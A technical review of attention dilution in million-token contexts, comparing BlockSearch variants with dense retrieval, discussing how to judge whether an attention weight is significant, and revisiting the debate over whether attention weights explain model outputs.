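Dilution affects which blocks the model selects, since the final attention still covers only k of them. Flatter weights don't change the order of the blocks within a single head, but they can change it when pooling compares weights from different heads. Suppose one head scores the target block 5 above the other blocks, while another head scores an irrelevant block 8 above the others. Among 16 blocks, the target gets a weight of 0.91 and the irrelevant block gets 0.995. Among the 15,625 blocks of a million-token text, they get 0.009 and 0.16. The irrelevant block's weight has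 gone from 1.1 times the target's to 17 times, so the target is more likely to be left out if many such blocks compete for the k places.

DashAttention selects blocks with entmax instead. The theorem shows that the pooled entropy then stays below a fixed fraction of its maximum if the number of blocks each head keeps grows no faster than n raised to a fixed power below 1. This guarantee is weak because a power of 0.9, for example, would allow a head to keep about 250,000 of a million items.

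Huang and colleagues tested DashAttention at 16,000 tokens, where it skipped about three quarters of the attention. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 83.6 on RULER, compared with 85.3 for full attention. InfLLMv2 and NSA, which select a fixed number of blocks, scored 78.9 and 55.0. But the 83.6 matches the paper's result for 32-token blocks. With 64-token blocks, the size used for InfLLMv2 and NSA, DashAttention scored 79.4.

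The highest score, 86.7, came from a model trained with DashAttention and tested with full softmax attention. Dilution was evidently not the main limit on performance at this length, so the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen at a million tokens.

### Ten thousand documents in one context

BlockSearch comes much closer to a direct test. Gollapudi and colleagues built it from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. They label each document with a random four-digit code, and the model answers a question by writing the code of the document it picks. Each document's tokens attend only to that document, and their positions restart at zero. Only the question attends to the whole collection. Adding documents therefore adds competitors for the question's attention but no unfamiliar positions, which complicate most other long-context experiments.

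Training used 256 documents at a time, and the tests used between 500 and 10,000. The questions came from three standard collections, 400 each from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The largest sets of documents contained between 950,000 and 1.2 million tokens. The main measure, Recall@1, is the percentage of questions for which the document the model ranks first is correct.

For comparison, Gollapudi and colleagues trained a dense retriever from the same base model on the same data. It converts the question and each document into one vector apiece and picks the document whose vector is closest to the question's. They also tested four changes to BlockSearch:

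- **Sink:** each layer learns a sink score, and during training the sink's threshold also rises with a simulated collection size.
- **SSMax:** each layer multiplies its scores by s log N, where N is the number of documents and s is learned.
- **Routing:** layer 16 ranks the documents by its attention scores, and later layers attend only to the top 256. This version uses the plain model's parameters unchanged.
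- **SSMax and routing:** the SSMax model also uses the shortlist.

| Version | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | Natural Questions, 8,607 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlockSearch | 95.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sink | 96.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| SSMax | 95.5 | 16.5 | 30.3 | 56.8 |
| Routing | 96.0 | 18.8 | 34.6 | 78.5 |
| SSMax and routing | 95.5 | 20.5 | 34.3 | 72.5 |
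| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 20.2 | 39.6 | 79.5 |

These values come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives slightly different values for three cells: 17.8 for SSMax on MS MARCO, and 20.0 and 74.5 for the combination on MS MARCO and HotpotQA, respectively. The differences don't change the overall pattern.

The sink fails, as the formula for its weights predicts. Gollapudi and colleagues normally switched the sink off for testing, so the sink's row mostly reflects the effect of training with it. Switching it on raised Recall@1 on the largest MS MARCO set only from 2.5 to 2.8.

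SSMax and routing both closed most of the gap to the dense retriever on MS MARCO and Natural Questions. With 400 questions, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the MS MARCO results don't show which is better. On HotpotQA, routing scored clearly higher, and adding SSMax to it didn't help.

Routing also cut the time per question at 10,000 documents from 4.5 to 0.8 seconds on eight GPUs. But BlockSearch needs about 101 GiB of memory to store that collection's keys and values, while the dense retriever's vectors take about 20 MB.

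### What happens in layer 19

In tests with 500 documents, BlockSearch settled on the first digit of its answer around layer 19. Gollapudi and colleagues split that layer's output into the part from the correct document and the part from everything else. They also measured the total attention weight on the correct document in the layer's six retrieval heads. The table gives medians over 100 MS MARCO questions.

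| Documents | Correct document's share of output | Size of output | Weight on correct document, plain | Weight on correct document, SSMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 45.4 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 36.9 | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 30.3 | 0.0018 | 0.019 |

The correct document's share of the output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output's size fell by only 36%. The layer kept writing almost as much, but with information from other documents. The shared first token of each document, which often acts as a sink, accounts for little of the change. Its share grew from 0.21 to 0.35, while the share from the content of wrong documents grew from 0.28 to 0.87. (The parts point in different directions, so the shares don't add up to one.)

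The outputs for different questions also became more alike, with their median cosine similarity rising from 0.47 to 0.90. Dilution should have this effect, because a head that averages over the whole collection gives nearly the same output for every question. If the heads had instead attended to a few wrong documents, different for each question, the outputs would probably have stayed more distinct.

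With 10,000 documents, SSMax raised the attention weight on the correct document elevenfold, to 0.019. That is far above an even share, but 98% of the weight still went elsewhere.

### A test of unfamiliar questions

Gollapudi and colleagues also tested the models on LIMIT, a benchmark of short invented biographies with questions such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?". Two biographies answer each question. The task is mainly matching words, which is hard for a retriever that must compress each biography into one vector. None of the models had trained on LIMIT.

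| Version | 46 documents | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlockSearch | 35.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Sink | 25.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SSMax | 50.1 | 19.6 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| SSMax and routing | 50.1 | 28.1 | 20.2 | 13.5 |
| Dense retriever | 17.6 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

At 10,000 documents, or about 1.7 million tokens, SSMax with routing beat the dense retriever by 13.5% to 2.9%. SSMax alone fell below the dense retriever, so sharpening was not enough for an unfamiliar task at this length. The results don't include routing without SSMax, so it is unclear whether both were needed.

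The advantage over dense retrieval didn't carry over to OBLIQ, a benchmark where the relevant passages are only indirectly related to the query. On the benchmark's mathematics task, which has about 3,500 documents, the first choice found 0.7% of the relevant passages for SSMax with routing and 1.4% for the dense retriever. Each query has many relevant passages, so even a perfect first choice would score low on this measure.

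### How much of the failure is dilution?

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute BlockSearch's collapse mainly to dilution. But larger collections also made the task harder for reasons unrelated to attention. Each MS MARCO question has 24 hard distractors, which are wrong documents that a larger embedding model rates as similar to the question. The 10,000-document collection contains all of them. Smaller collections keep the 400 correct documents and fill the remaining places at random from the rest. With 500 documents, the chance that the collection includes any of a given question's hard distractors is therefore 1 in 4 or slightly less.

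| Documents | Average number of a question's hard distractors | Plain BlockSearch | Dense retriever | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| 5,000 | 12 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 16.2 |

The second column follows from how the collections were filled, and the other columns give Recall@1 on MS MARCO. The dense retriever compares the question with each document separately, so adding documents can't dilute its scores. Its recall still fell from 95.5 to 20.2 because the task got harder. The plain model lost 20 points more than that, and this additional loss needs another explanation.

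Google's Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0 to 16.2, which Gollapudi and colleagues cite as evidence that the collapse isn't specific to their model. But Gemini stayed within 4 points of the dense retriever at every size, so the harder task could explain nearly all of the drop. Outsiders also can't inspect Gemini's attention weights. HotpotQA is better evidence of a failure inside BlockSearch, because the dense retriever still scored 79.5 at 10,000 documents while the plain model scored 0.5.

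The scores in layer 19 show that the increase in competitors explains only part of that failure. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the ratio of the correct document's weight to the weight of the rest fell by a factor of about 2,800, or 7.94 on a natural-log scale. Having twenty times as many equally strong competitors would account for a factor of 20, or 3.00 on that scale. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.94 to a fall in the correct document's score relative to the others.

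That division probably understates the effect of the added documents, because the collection grew 20-fold while the number of hard distractors per question grew about 96-fold. If hard distractors supplied nearly all the competing weight, the increase in their number would account for 4.56 of the 7.94. The correct document would then have kept about 5% of the weight, compared with 19% if the competing weight had grown only 20-fold. It actually got 0.18%, so under either assumption its score must have fallen relative to the other documents' scores.

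This loss could itself result from dilution in earlier layers. A document's keys barely depend on the size of the collection, because its tokens attend only to one another. The codes do change with the collection, but keeping them fixed altered the correct document's highest score by at most 0.17, so most of the change must come from the query. By layer 19, the query has gathered information from the whole collection in every earlier layer. If those layers mixed in too much irrelevant content, the query would match the correct document less well. Veličković and colleagues expected dilution to carry over from one layer to the next in a similar way.

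Sharpening can't help a head that ranks the wrong document first, whatever the cause. With 500 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked the correct document first for 98% of questions. This fell to 51% with 2,500 documents, 33% with 5,000 and 8% with 10,000. The best layer reached 14% with 10,000 documents. Individual heads still did better than the model's answers, which were right 0.2% of the time, but few correct rankings were left to sharpen.

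The paper's results table contradicts these percentages, with values between 96% and 100% for the same measure in layer 19 at every size. The lower figures are more credible because they fit the abstract's claim that the signal in individual heads weakens as the collection grows, and because a second model gave a similar result of at most 15% in any layer.

The model with SSMax answered 16.5% of the MS MARCO questions correctly, about twice the 8% for which any head in the plain model's layer 19 had the right ranking. SSMax therefore probably didn't work only by sharpening that layer. It changes the scores in all 28 layers, and the model was trained with it from the start, so the queries at layer 19 may produce the right ranking more often.

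Routing gives stronger causal evidence because it changes what the later layers can attend to without changing any parameters. Keeping only 256 documents after layer 16 raised HotpotQA accuracy from 0.5 to 78.5, so the discarded documents must have caused most of the plain model's failure on that dataset. The ranking in layer 19 could also be repaired, since the earlier layers had still processed the full collection.

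But besides reducing dilution, routing removes documents that might have outranked the correct one later, and it limits the later layers to 256 documents, the same number as in training. We therefore can't tell from its success whether the original problem was dilution, wrong ranking or a general mismatch with training.

It also leaves a ranking problem that dilution can't explain. On MS MARCO, layer 16 kept the correct document in its shortlist for 96% of questions, yet the model picked it for only 18.8%. The dense retriever did about as well on the full collection, so the main difficulty is probably telling the correct document from very similar ones. Some of those may also be valid answers. Gollapudi and colleagues used a language model to filter mislabelled distractors out of the training data, but they don't describe a similar filter for the test questions.

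Both models whose attention was examined are small. The second, built from SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, failed earlier, with a Recall@1 of only 1.0 on MS MARCO at 5,000 documents. MSA-4B, which is about seven times the size of BlockSearch and had much more long-context training, still scored 16.0 on MS MARCO and 75.5 on HotpotQA at 10,000 documents. So scores need not collapse to nearly zero at a million tokens. But MSA-4B also uses sparse attention, so its scores don't show whether a larger model with full softmax attention could learn large enough margins without help.

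## What counts as a significant weight when an even share is one in a million?

With 10,000 documents in its context, the plain BlockSearch model gave the correct one a median of 0.18% of the attention weight in its retrieval heads. That is 18 times an even share among the documents, but about 99.8% of the weight still went elsewhere. Whether such a weight is significant depends on whether a researcher compares it with a fixed number, the uniform baseline, another token's weight, a chosen share of the total, or the weights expected by chance.

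### Fixed cut-offs

Under the simplest rule, a weight is significant if it exceeds a fixed number such as 0.2. The weight measures how much of the weighted average comes from one token. Because the weights sum to one, at most four tokens can exceed 0.2 at any context length.

Studies of attention sinks often count a head as having a sink at a token if the average weight that token receives from itself and every later token exceeds a cut-off. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) normally sets the cut-off at 0.3, and reports that in 64-token texts, 99% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B had a sink at the first token.

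In very short texts, a head can pass without favouring any token. Kiya and colleagues also ran five models on texts that repeat a single token. At 64 tokens, no head passed any cut-off from 0.2 to 0.5. At 16 tokens, many heads passed a cut-off of 0.2. Kiya and colleagues explain that weights are higher in short texts, so normal fluctuations can carry them over the line. In fact, no fluctuation is necessary. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and its predecessors, the first token gets all of its own attention, half of the second token's, a third of the third's, and so on. The average over 16 tokens is

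(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16)/16 = 0.211.

The average even share is 0.074 at 64 tokens and 0.000014 at a million. A cut-off of 0.3 is therefore about 4 times the average at 64 tokens and about 21,000 times the average at a million.

The choice of cut-off can also change a finding. In another experiment, Kiya and colleagues forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, which turned it into a sink. The table gives the share of heads in Llama-2-7B that had a sink at that token.

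| Cut-off | Texts of 32 tokens | Texts of 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.1% |

At 0.2 the sink looks almost independent of length, and at 0.5 it nearly disappears. Part of the decline comes from averaging, because the forced token's weight of 1 on itself is one of 17 weights averaged in the shorter texts and one of 241 in the longer ones.

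### Multiples of the uniform baseline

Dividing a weight by 1/n corrects for length. Writing out the softmax formula shows what this ratio measures:

n·aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [average of exp(sⱼ) over all n tokens].

The multiple compares a token's weight with the average token's weight. It stays about the same as a text grows, as long as the added text has a similar mix of scores.

Huang and colleagues use this measure in their paper on threshold attention. They average the first token's weight over all queries, as in the sink studies, and divide the result by the average under even attention. A repeated-token text with even attention therefore has a ratio of 1 at every length. In their small softmax model, the first token's ratio rose sharply as the text grew, while in their threshold model it stayed near or below 1.

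A sink's ratio can rise even if its weight doesn't, because the highest possible ratio rises with context length. If the first token's average weight stayed at 0.6, its ratio would still climb from 8 at 64 tokens to 82 at 1,024.

A large multiple can also describe a very small amount: among a million tokens, 100 times the baseline is only 0.01% of the weight.

### Log-ratios between tokens

When one divides the weight of one token by the weight of another, the softmax denominator cancels:

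log(aᵢ/aⱼ) = β(sᵢ − sⱼ).

The context length n doesn't appear in the log-ratio between a target and a competitor, so extra competitors can't affect it. If the log-ratio falls as the text grows, the two scores or β must have changed.

β matters for models that apply a length correction. Scalable-Softmax doubles β between a thousand and a million tokens, so a log-ratio of 5 becomes 10 even if the underlying scores stay the same. Dividing by β recovers the difference in the scores.

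Hilton-Jones, Norman and Zhu (2026), in *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry*, use this property to distinguish weights that shrink only because the text is long from attention that no longer discriminates between tokens. They show that, under idealised conditions, relative differences between weights persist however long the text gets. For more realistic conditions, they work out how strongly a model must adjust its scores to keep clearly favouring some tokens over others.

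Their measure is the Aitchison distance, which comes from the statistics of proportions. To find how far a head's weights are from an even spread, take the logarithm of each weight, subtract the average logarithm, square the results, add them up and take the square root. For softmax weights, this equals

β·√n·(standard deviation of the scores).

Doubling β therefore doubles the distance. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, note that Hilton-Jones and colleagues derive such a linear relation between temperature scaling and distance. Because of the factor √n, the distance also grows with context length, so comparisons between lengths need care. With a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, the distance from an even spread is 32 for a thousand tokens and 1,000 for a million, although the scores vary equally in both.

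Log-ratios don't reflect the absolute size of the weights. Two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.0009 have the same log-ratio as two with weights of a billionth and a trillionth, but the second pair contributes almost nothing to the output. A token's log-ratio also depends on which competitor one picks.

Weights of exactly zero are another difficulty, because zero has no logarithm. Papamichalis and Ruane replace any zeros that remain after masking with 0.000001. This is far below an even share in the 64-token windows they use for language models, which is 0.016. Among a million tokens, it would equal an even share, so the replacement would give a token with zero weight an average weight.

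### The smallest set that holds most of the weight

Another approach adds up the tokens' weights, largest first, until they reach a chosen share of the total, such as 95%. Methods that skip part of the attention computation use this approach to determine how much of the context a head can drop.

Being in the 95% set is poor evidence that a token stands out. In the Gaussian model with a standard deviation of 2, the set contains 36% of the tokens, and the smallest weight in it is only 0.28 times an even share. If attention is perfectly even, the set contains 95% of the tokens, and which ones it leaves out is arbitrary.

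A token with one of the highest weights may still not make a distinct contribution. Mudarisov and colleagues multiplied each token's vector by its weight, then tested how many of the N highest-weight tokens in each GPT-2 head they could separate geometrically from the remaining tokens. The proportion they could separate fell as N increased to about 16, then levelled off between 70% and 85%.

A sink can also reach the set's target by itself. Papamichalis and Ruane found that in Llama-3.2-1B the first token held an average of 84% of the attention to the first 64 tokens. In a head with that share, a set with an 80% target would contain only the first token.

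The AdaRoPE paper by Wang and colleagues uses the effective number of tokens, which doesn't require choosing a percentage, but an attention sink can dominate this measure too.

### How large a weight does chance produce?

Even if no token is relevant, some token must have the highest score. Suppose the scores follow the Gaussian model, with standard deviation σ. If m is the largest of n draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, the highest score is σm. The average exponentiated score is about e^(σ²/2), so the largest weight is about

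e^(σm − σ²/2) times the uniform baseline.

On average, m is 3.24 for a thousand tokens and 4.86 for a million. (The earlier approximation, √(2 log n), is somewhat high at these lengths.)

| Standard deviation of scores | Context length | Typical largest multiple of the baseline | Typical largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 78 | 0.00008 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 90 | 0.09 |
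| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,250 | 0.002 |

A fixed multiple of the baseline is therefore not a safe test of significance. Among a million irrelevant tokens, the expected number with weights above 100 times the baseline is 0.17 if σ is 1 and about 480 if σ is 2.

The right threshold also depends on how many weights the researcher looked at. Searching a whole model for any large weight calls for a higher threshold than checking one sentence's key token in one head. The next table gives the multiple that chance would exceed in 5% of searches, assuming a million tokens, a σ of 1 and, for the searches across heads, 1,024 independent heads.

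| What the researcher checks | Multiple needed |
|---|---|
| One token chosen in advance, in one head | 3.1 |
| One token chosen in advance, in any of 1,024 heads | 30 |
| Any token, in one head | 124 |
| Any token, in any of 1,024 heads | 390 |

Choosing heads on separate data avoids much of this penalty. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) studied models that read a series of letters and were then asked which of two target letters was more common. They used one set of conversations to identify the heads that respond to the letters and another to measure those heads' attention. A head that looked selective by luck in the first set would have no advantage in the second.

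The cut-off in Huang and colleagues' threshold attention can also serve as a significance test. Applied to scores with standard deviation σ, it is

σ√(2 log[(n + 1)/κ]),

where κ is again the number of false matches to tolerate. With κ = 1 and a million tokens, the cut-off is 5.26σ, which corresponds to 116 times the baseline if σ is 1 and about 5,000 times if σ is 2. It is conservative for Gaussian scores, since on average only 0.07 irrelevant tokens would pass. The limit applies to one query in one head, so a search across many heads needs a smaller κ.

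### Real scores need a measured comparison

Real scores are neither independent nor Gaussian, and these two differences can change the result in opposite directions. If each block of ten neighbouring tokens had the same score, a million tokens would contain only 100,000 independent draws. With σ = 1, the largest multiple would drop from 78 to about 49, but ten adjacent tokens would each reach it.

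Heavier tails have a much larger effect. A Laplace distribution produces more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. If the scores followed a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest weight among a million tokens would typically be about 7,000 times the baseline. Estimating σ from ordinary tokens is therefore not enough to set the threshold, which depends mostly on the rare tokens with extreme scores.

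It is safer to measure how much weight irrelevant text gets. A researcher could replace the target sentence with an unrelated sentence of the same length, at the same position, and record its weight from the same query. If the target were no more relevant than the replacements, it would outweigh all of 999 replacements only about one time in a thousand. For a search across heads, the researcher would record the largest multiple of the even share in any head for each replacement, and compare the target's multiple with those maxima.

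Each choice of irrelevant text tests something different:

- **Shuffled words** keep the vocabulary but destroy the grammar. Later layers then process unnatural text, which may itself change the spread of scores.
- **Unrelated sentences** keep the grammar. But a target can beat them merely by being on the right topic.
- **Near misses**, such as the same sentence about a different city, test whether the head distinguishes the right fact from similar ones.
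- **A different question** leaves the text and every position unchanged. It shows whether a sentence gets weight because of the question or gets it from almost any query, as a sink does.

Running a million-token context 999 times takes a lot of compute. A researcher can use less by comparing the sentence with others of similar length and position in the same context.

### Should the sink count?

Removing a sink and rescaling the remaining weights can change every measure of significance except the log-ratios between the remaining tokens. If a sink holds 84% of the weight, removing it makes every other weight 6.25 times larger. Among a million tokens, one with a weight of 0.00002 would go from 20 times the baseline to 125 times, just above the threshold of 124 for any token in one head.

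The chance calculation must treat the sink the same way as the weights being tested. The figure of 78 for the largest of a million irrelevant weights assumes no sink. If the sink is included, the figure drops to about 12, so comparing a weight from the full distribution with 78 would miss tokens that stand out.

Papamichalis and Ruane measured how often removing the sink changes which heads appear more similar. In each of ten pretrained models, they sampled 50,000 sets of three heads and asked which of two heads had an attention pattern more similar to the third's. Removing the sink changed the answer in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and the similarity measure. In the two Llama models, the rate was 44% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if the answers with and without the sink were unrelated.

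They also give an exact formula for the sink's effect on entropy. If the sink's weight is s and the other tokens' weights, rescaled to sum to one, have entropy H_content, the full entropy is

H = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) + (1 − s)·H_content.

A growing sink can therefore reduce total entropy without changing how the head divides attention among the other tokens. In Pythia-1B, an open model with published training snapshots, total entropy fell by about 1.6 during training, while content entropy changed by only 0.07. Papamichalis and Ruane attribute 95% of the fall to something other than sharper attention to content. That share was only 30% in the smallest Pythia model, so the sink isn't always the main cause.

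Removing the sink doesn't always improve practical decisions, such as which heads to delete. Papamichalis and Ruane deleted the 20% of heads that looked most redundant by one standard similarity measure. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15 to 2,094 when they chose the heads with the sink included and to 71 when they removed the sink first. In Pythia-1.4B, perplexity rose from 20 to 33 with the sink included and to 593 without it. The sink's weight evidently distinguishes useful heads in some models and obscures the differences between heads in others.

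Removing only the first token may also leave another sink behind. Many models place a special marker at the start of every text. When Kiya and colleagues swapped this marker with the 16th token in Llama-2-7B, 92% of heads still had a sink at the first position and 76% had one at the marker's new position. Researchers should therefore identify sinks by checking which tokens get high weights across many unrelated queries.

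### Token, sentence or document?

The natural way to measure a passage of k tokens is to add up their weights and compare the sum with an even share of k/n. For a 100-token document in a million-token context, that share is one in 10,000. The document's multiple of its even share is the average of its tokens' multiples, so one token can have a much higher multiple than the document. If one token holds 0.18% of the weight and the other 99 hold almost nothing, the token is at 1,800 times its even share and the document is at 18 times its own.

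Both figures are correct, but each needs to be compared with what chance would produce for it. If token scores are independent and Gaussian with σ = 1, high and low weights mostly average out within a document, and the largest of 10,000 document totals would typically be a little under twice an even share. If all the tokens in a document had the same score, perhaps because they concern the same topic, nothing would average out and the largest total would be about 29 times an even share. Real documents probably lie between these extremes, and correlation within documents matters more for totals than for single tokens.

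Under even attention, a 500-token document gets five times the total weight of a 100-token one, so comparing both with 1/(number of documents) would make the longer one look important. Comparing each document's weight with its share of the tokens avoids this. Comparing only the strongest token in each document still favors the longer one, because it has more tokens that could have a high weight.

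The unit can also be a sensor channel instead of a stretch of text. *A Compositional Data Analysis Framework for Diagnosing LLM Reasoning over Time Series* (Erkan, Yozgatlıgil and Akyıldız, 2026) studies how models divide attention among such channels. It applies the log-ratio transformation to each channel's share, because shares that must sum to one can produce misleading correlations. If one channel's share rises, the others must fall on average even if their scores don't change.

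Xue and colleagues measure each letter's share of the attention that goes to letters. When the answer follows 40 letters, an even share is 1/40, however many tokens the instructions and conversation markers contain. This baseline helps show which letters the model attends to, but not whether the letters together receive most of the attention or almost none. For the model's written reasoning, they instead report how all the attention is divided among the original letters, copied letters, written counts, conclusions and other text. This can show attention shifting from the original letters to the written counts, which the letters-only measure would miss.

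### The yardsticks applied to BlockSearch

Whether BlockSearch's median weights on the correct document count as significant depends on the yardstick. In the last two rows, σ is the spread of scores between whole documents, where each document has a Gaussian score.

| Measure | Plain, 500 documents | Plain, 10,000 | SSMax, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the correct document | 0.82 | 0.0018 | 0.019 |
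| Above a cut-off of 0.2? | yes | no | no |
| Multiple of an even share | 410 | 18 | 190 |
| Log-ratio to the average of the other documents | 7.7 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Most documents that could have a higher weight | 0 | 554 | 51 |
| Largest multiple by chance, σ = 1 | 13 | 29 | 29 |
| Largest multiple by chance, σ = 2 | 59 | 300 | 300 |

The fall in the plain model's log-ratio from 7.7 to 2.9 reflects the relative loss of score in layer 19 described earlier.

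The plain model's multiple of 18 is smaller than the largest multiple that chance would produce among 10,000 documents, even if σ is 1. But the researchers knew which document was correct, so they didn't have to search for the largest weight. For one document chosen in advance, chance would produce a multiple of 18 or more about once in 2,900 cases if σ is 1, and once in 140 if σ is 2. The heads gave the correct document at least that multiple in about half of the 100 questions, far more often than chance would explain under either assumption.

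Someone who doesn't know the answer couldn't use that result to find the document. With 10,000 irrelevant documents, chance alone would put three or four of them at 18 times an even share or more if σ is 1, and about 72 of them if σ is 2. So a weight can be strong evidence that a head carries some information about the target and still be useless for identifying it.

SSMax's 190 is harder to explain by chance, but chance could still produce it in a search. It is above the expected maximum for σ = 1 but below the one for σ = 2. Sharpening also increases the spread of irrelevant scores, so the plain model's σ would be the wrong one to use. Counting how often wrong documents in the same runs reach 190 could directly resolve whether chance explains it.

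All of these multiples are calculated as if the documents held the whole weight between them. If the shared first token held half of it, removing that token would double the multiples to 36 and 380, but the log-ratio between the correct document and any wrong one would stay the same.

### Which yardstick suits which question?

| Question | Suitable yardstick | Treatment of the sink |
|---|---|---|
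| How much of the head's weighted average comes from this token? | The weight itself, with a fixed cut-off if necessary | Keep it |
| Does the head favour this token over a typical one? | Multiple of the baseline | Remove it |
| Does the head separate the target from a particular competitor as the text grows? | Log-ratio, divided by β | Makes no difference |
| How many tokens must a faster method keep? | Smallest set holding the chosen share | Keep it, and count it separately |
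| Could a search have found a weight this large by luck? | Comparison with irrelevant text, using the same search | Treat it the same way in both |

Claiming that a head has found one fact among a million tokens requires both the token's weight and a comparison with irrelevant text. A token with 124 times the even share may have passed the test for chance in one head, but it still supplies only 0.012% of the weighted average.

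## Does a significant weight show what influenced the output?

A significant weight shows where a head collected information, but not how much that information changed what the model wrote. Researchers measure that effect with an ablation, in which they remove the token, run the model again and compare the outputs. Plain attention weights often predict ablation results poorly, but they do much better once researchers have used ablations to learn which heads to trust.

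### Why weight and influence can differ

A head adds up value vectors, not weights. If uᵢ is token i's value vector after the layer's output matrix has converted it, the head's output is

y = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

The size of token i's contribution, aᵢuᵢ, depends on the length of uᵢ as well as on the weight. A sink with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.05 contributes a vector of length 0.03. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.1, more than three times as long. Contributions also have directions, so two large ones can cancel.

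After the first layer, the vector at a position contains information from other positions, so an attention weight measures attention to the position more than to the word there. A head that attends to a full stop may be collecting a summary of the sentence before it. A word can also influence the output through intermediate positions, even if the final position gives it almost no weight.

Later layers may then leave a large contribution unused or amplify a small one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how much their outputs favour one answer word over another. It doesn't assume that these amounts add up to the effect of changing the heads, because the final normalisation and the later layers can respond nonlinearly.

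### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about whether attention weights show what influenced the output before today's long-context models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied LSTMs with a single attention step on top. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions and identifying diagnoses in hospital notes.

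Their first test ranked words by attention weight and by how much the output changed when each word was removed. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. Without ties, a τ of 0.44 means the two rankings put 72% of word pairs in the same order. In simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention step, τ was about 0.375 higher on average. This suggests much of the disagreement came from mixing words together before attention.

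In a second test, they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and often found very different ones. One exception was patients whom the model identified as diabetic, where a few words were strong evidence and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

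In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the first test convincing but rejected the conclusions drawn from the second. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example, by shuffling or by an automated search, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. A classifier that reduces 179 words to one number can also reach that number in many ways, so finding another set of weights doesn't show that the original set didn't influence the output.

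They also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one news dataset, forcing equal weights lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so there was little reason to expect shuffling the weights to matter there.

For a fairer test, they trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They then gave each model's attention weights to a simpler network that processed every word separately, and measured that network's F1 score.

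| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three of the four tasks and a very close second on anaemia, so they evidently picked out informative words. But the original model may not have relied on those words, so this test doesn't overturn the finding that the weights agree only weakly with ablations.

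*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of each contribution aᵢuᵢ in BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT puts large weights on the marker that separates two passages, but the marker's value vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (the rank correlation was −0.69), so its contribution was small. This helps explain an earlier finding that changing the marker's weight hardly affected BERT's predictions.

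For tokens other than special markers, commas and full stops, the correlation was only −0.06. The lengths of a head's value vectors typically varied by about 22% around their average. Weights are therefore a reasonable guide to the size of an ordinary token's contribution, but a poor guide to a sink's. In BERT, common words also had shorter value vectors than rare ones, although their weights showed no such pattern.

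*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned why researchers were using attention to find out which input tokens influenced the output. It argued that they should instead use methods designed to measure that, such as gradients, which estimate how the output responds to small changes in each token.

### Checking attention against ablation

More recent work uses attention to predict the effects of ablations, which take a lot of compute to run. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) tested this on news summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. It used 400 examples from each dataset and scored every sentence or token in the context.

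They checked the scores in two ways. First, they removed the five highest-scoring pieces and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. Second, they removed random sets of pieces and calculated how well the scores predicted the answer's probability after each removal. They removed each piece by blocking attention to it in every head and layer, which also cuts off indirect routes.

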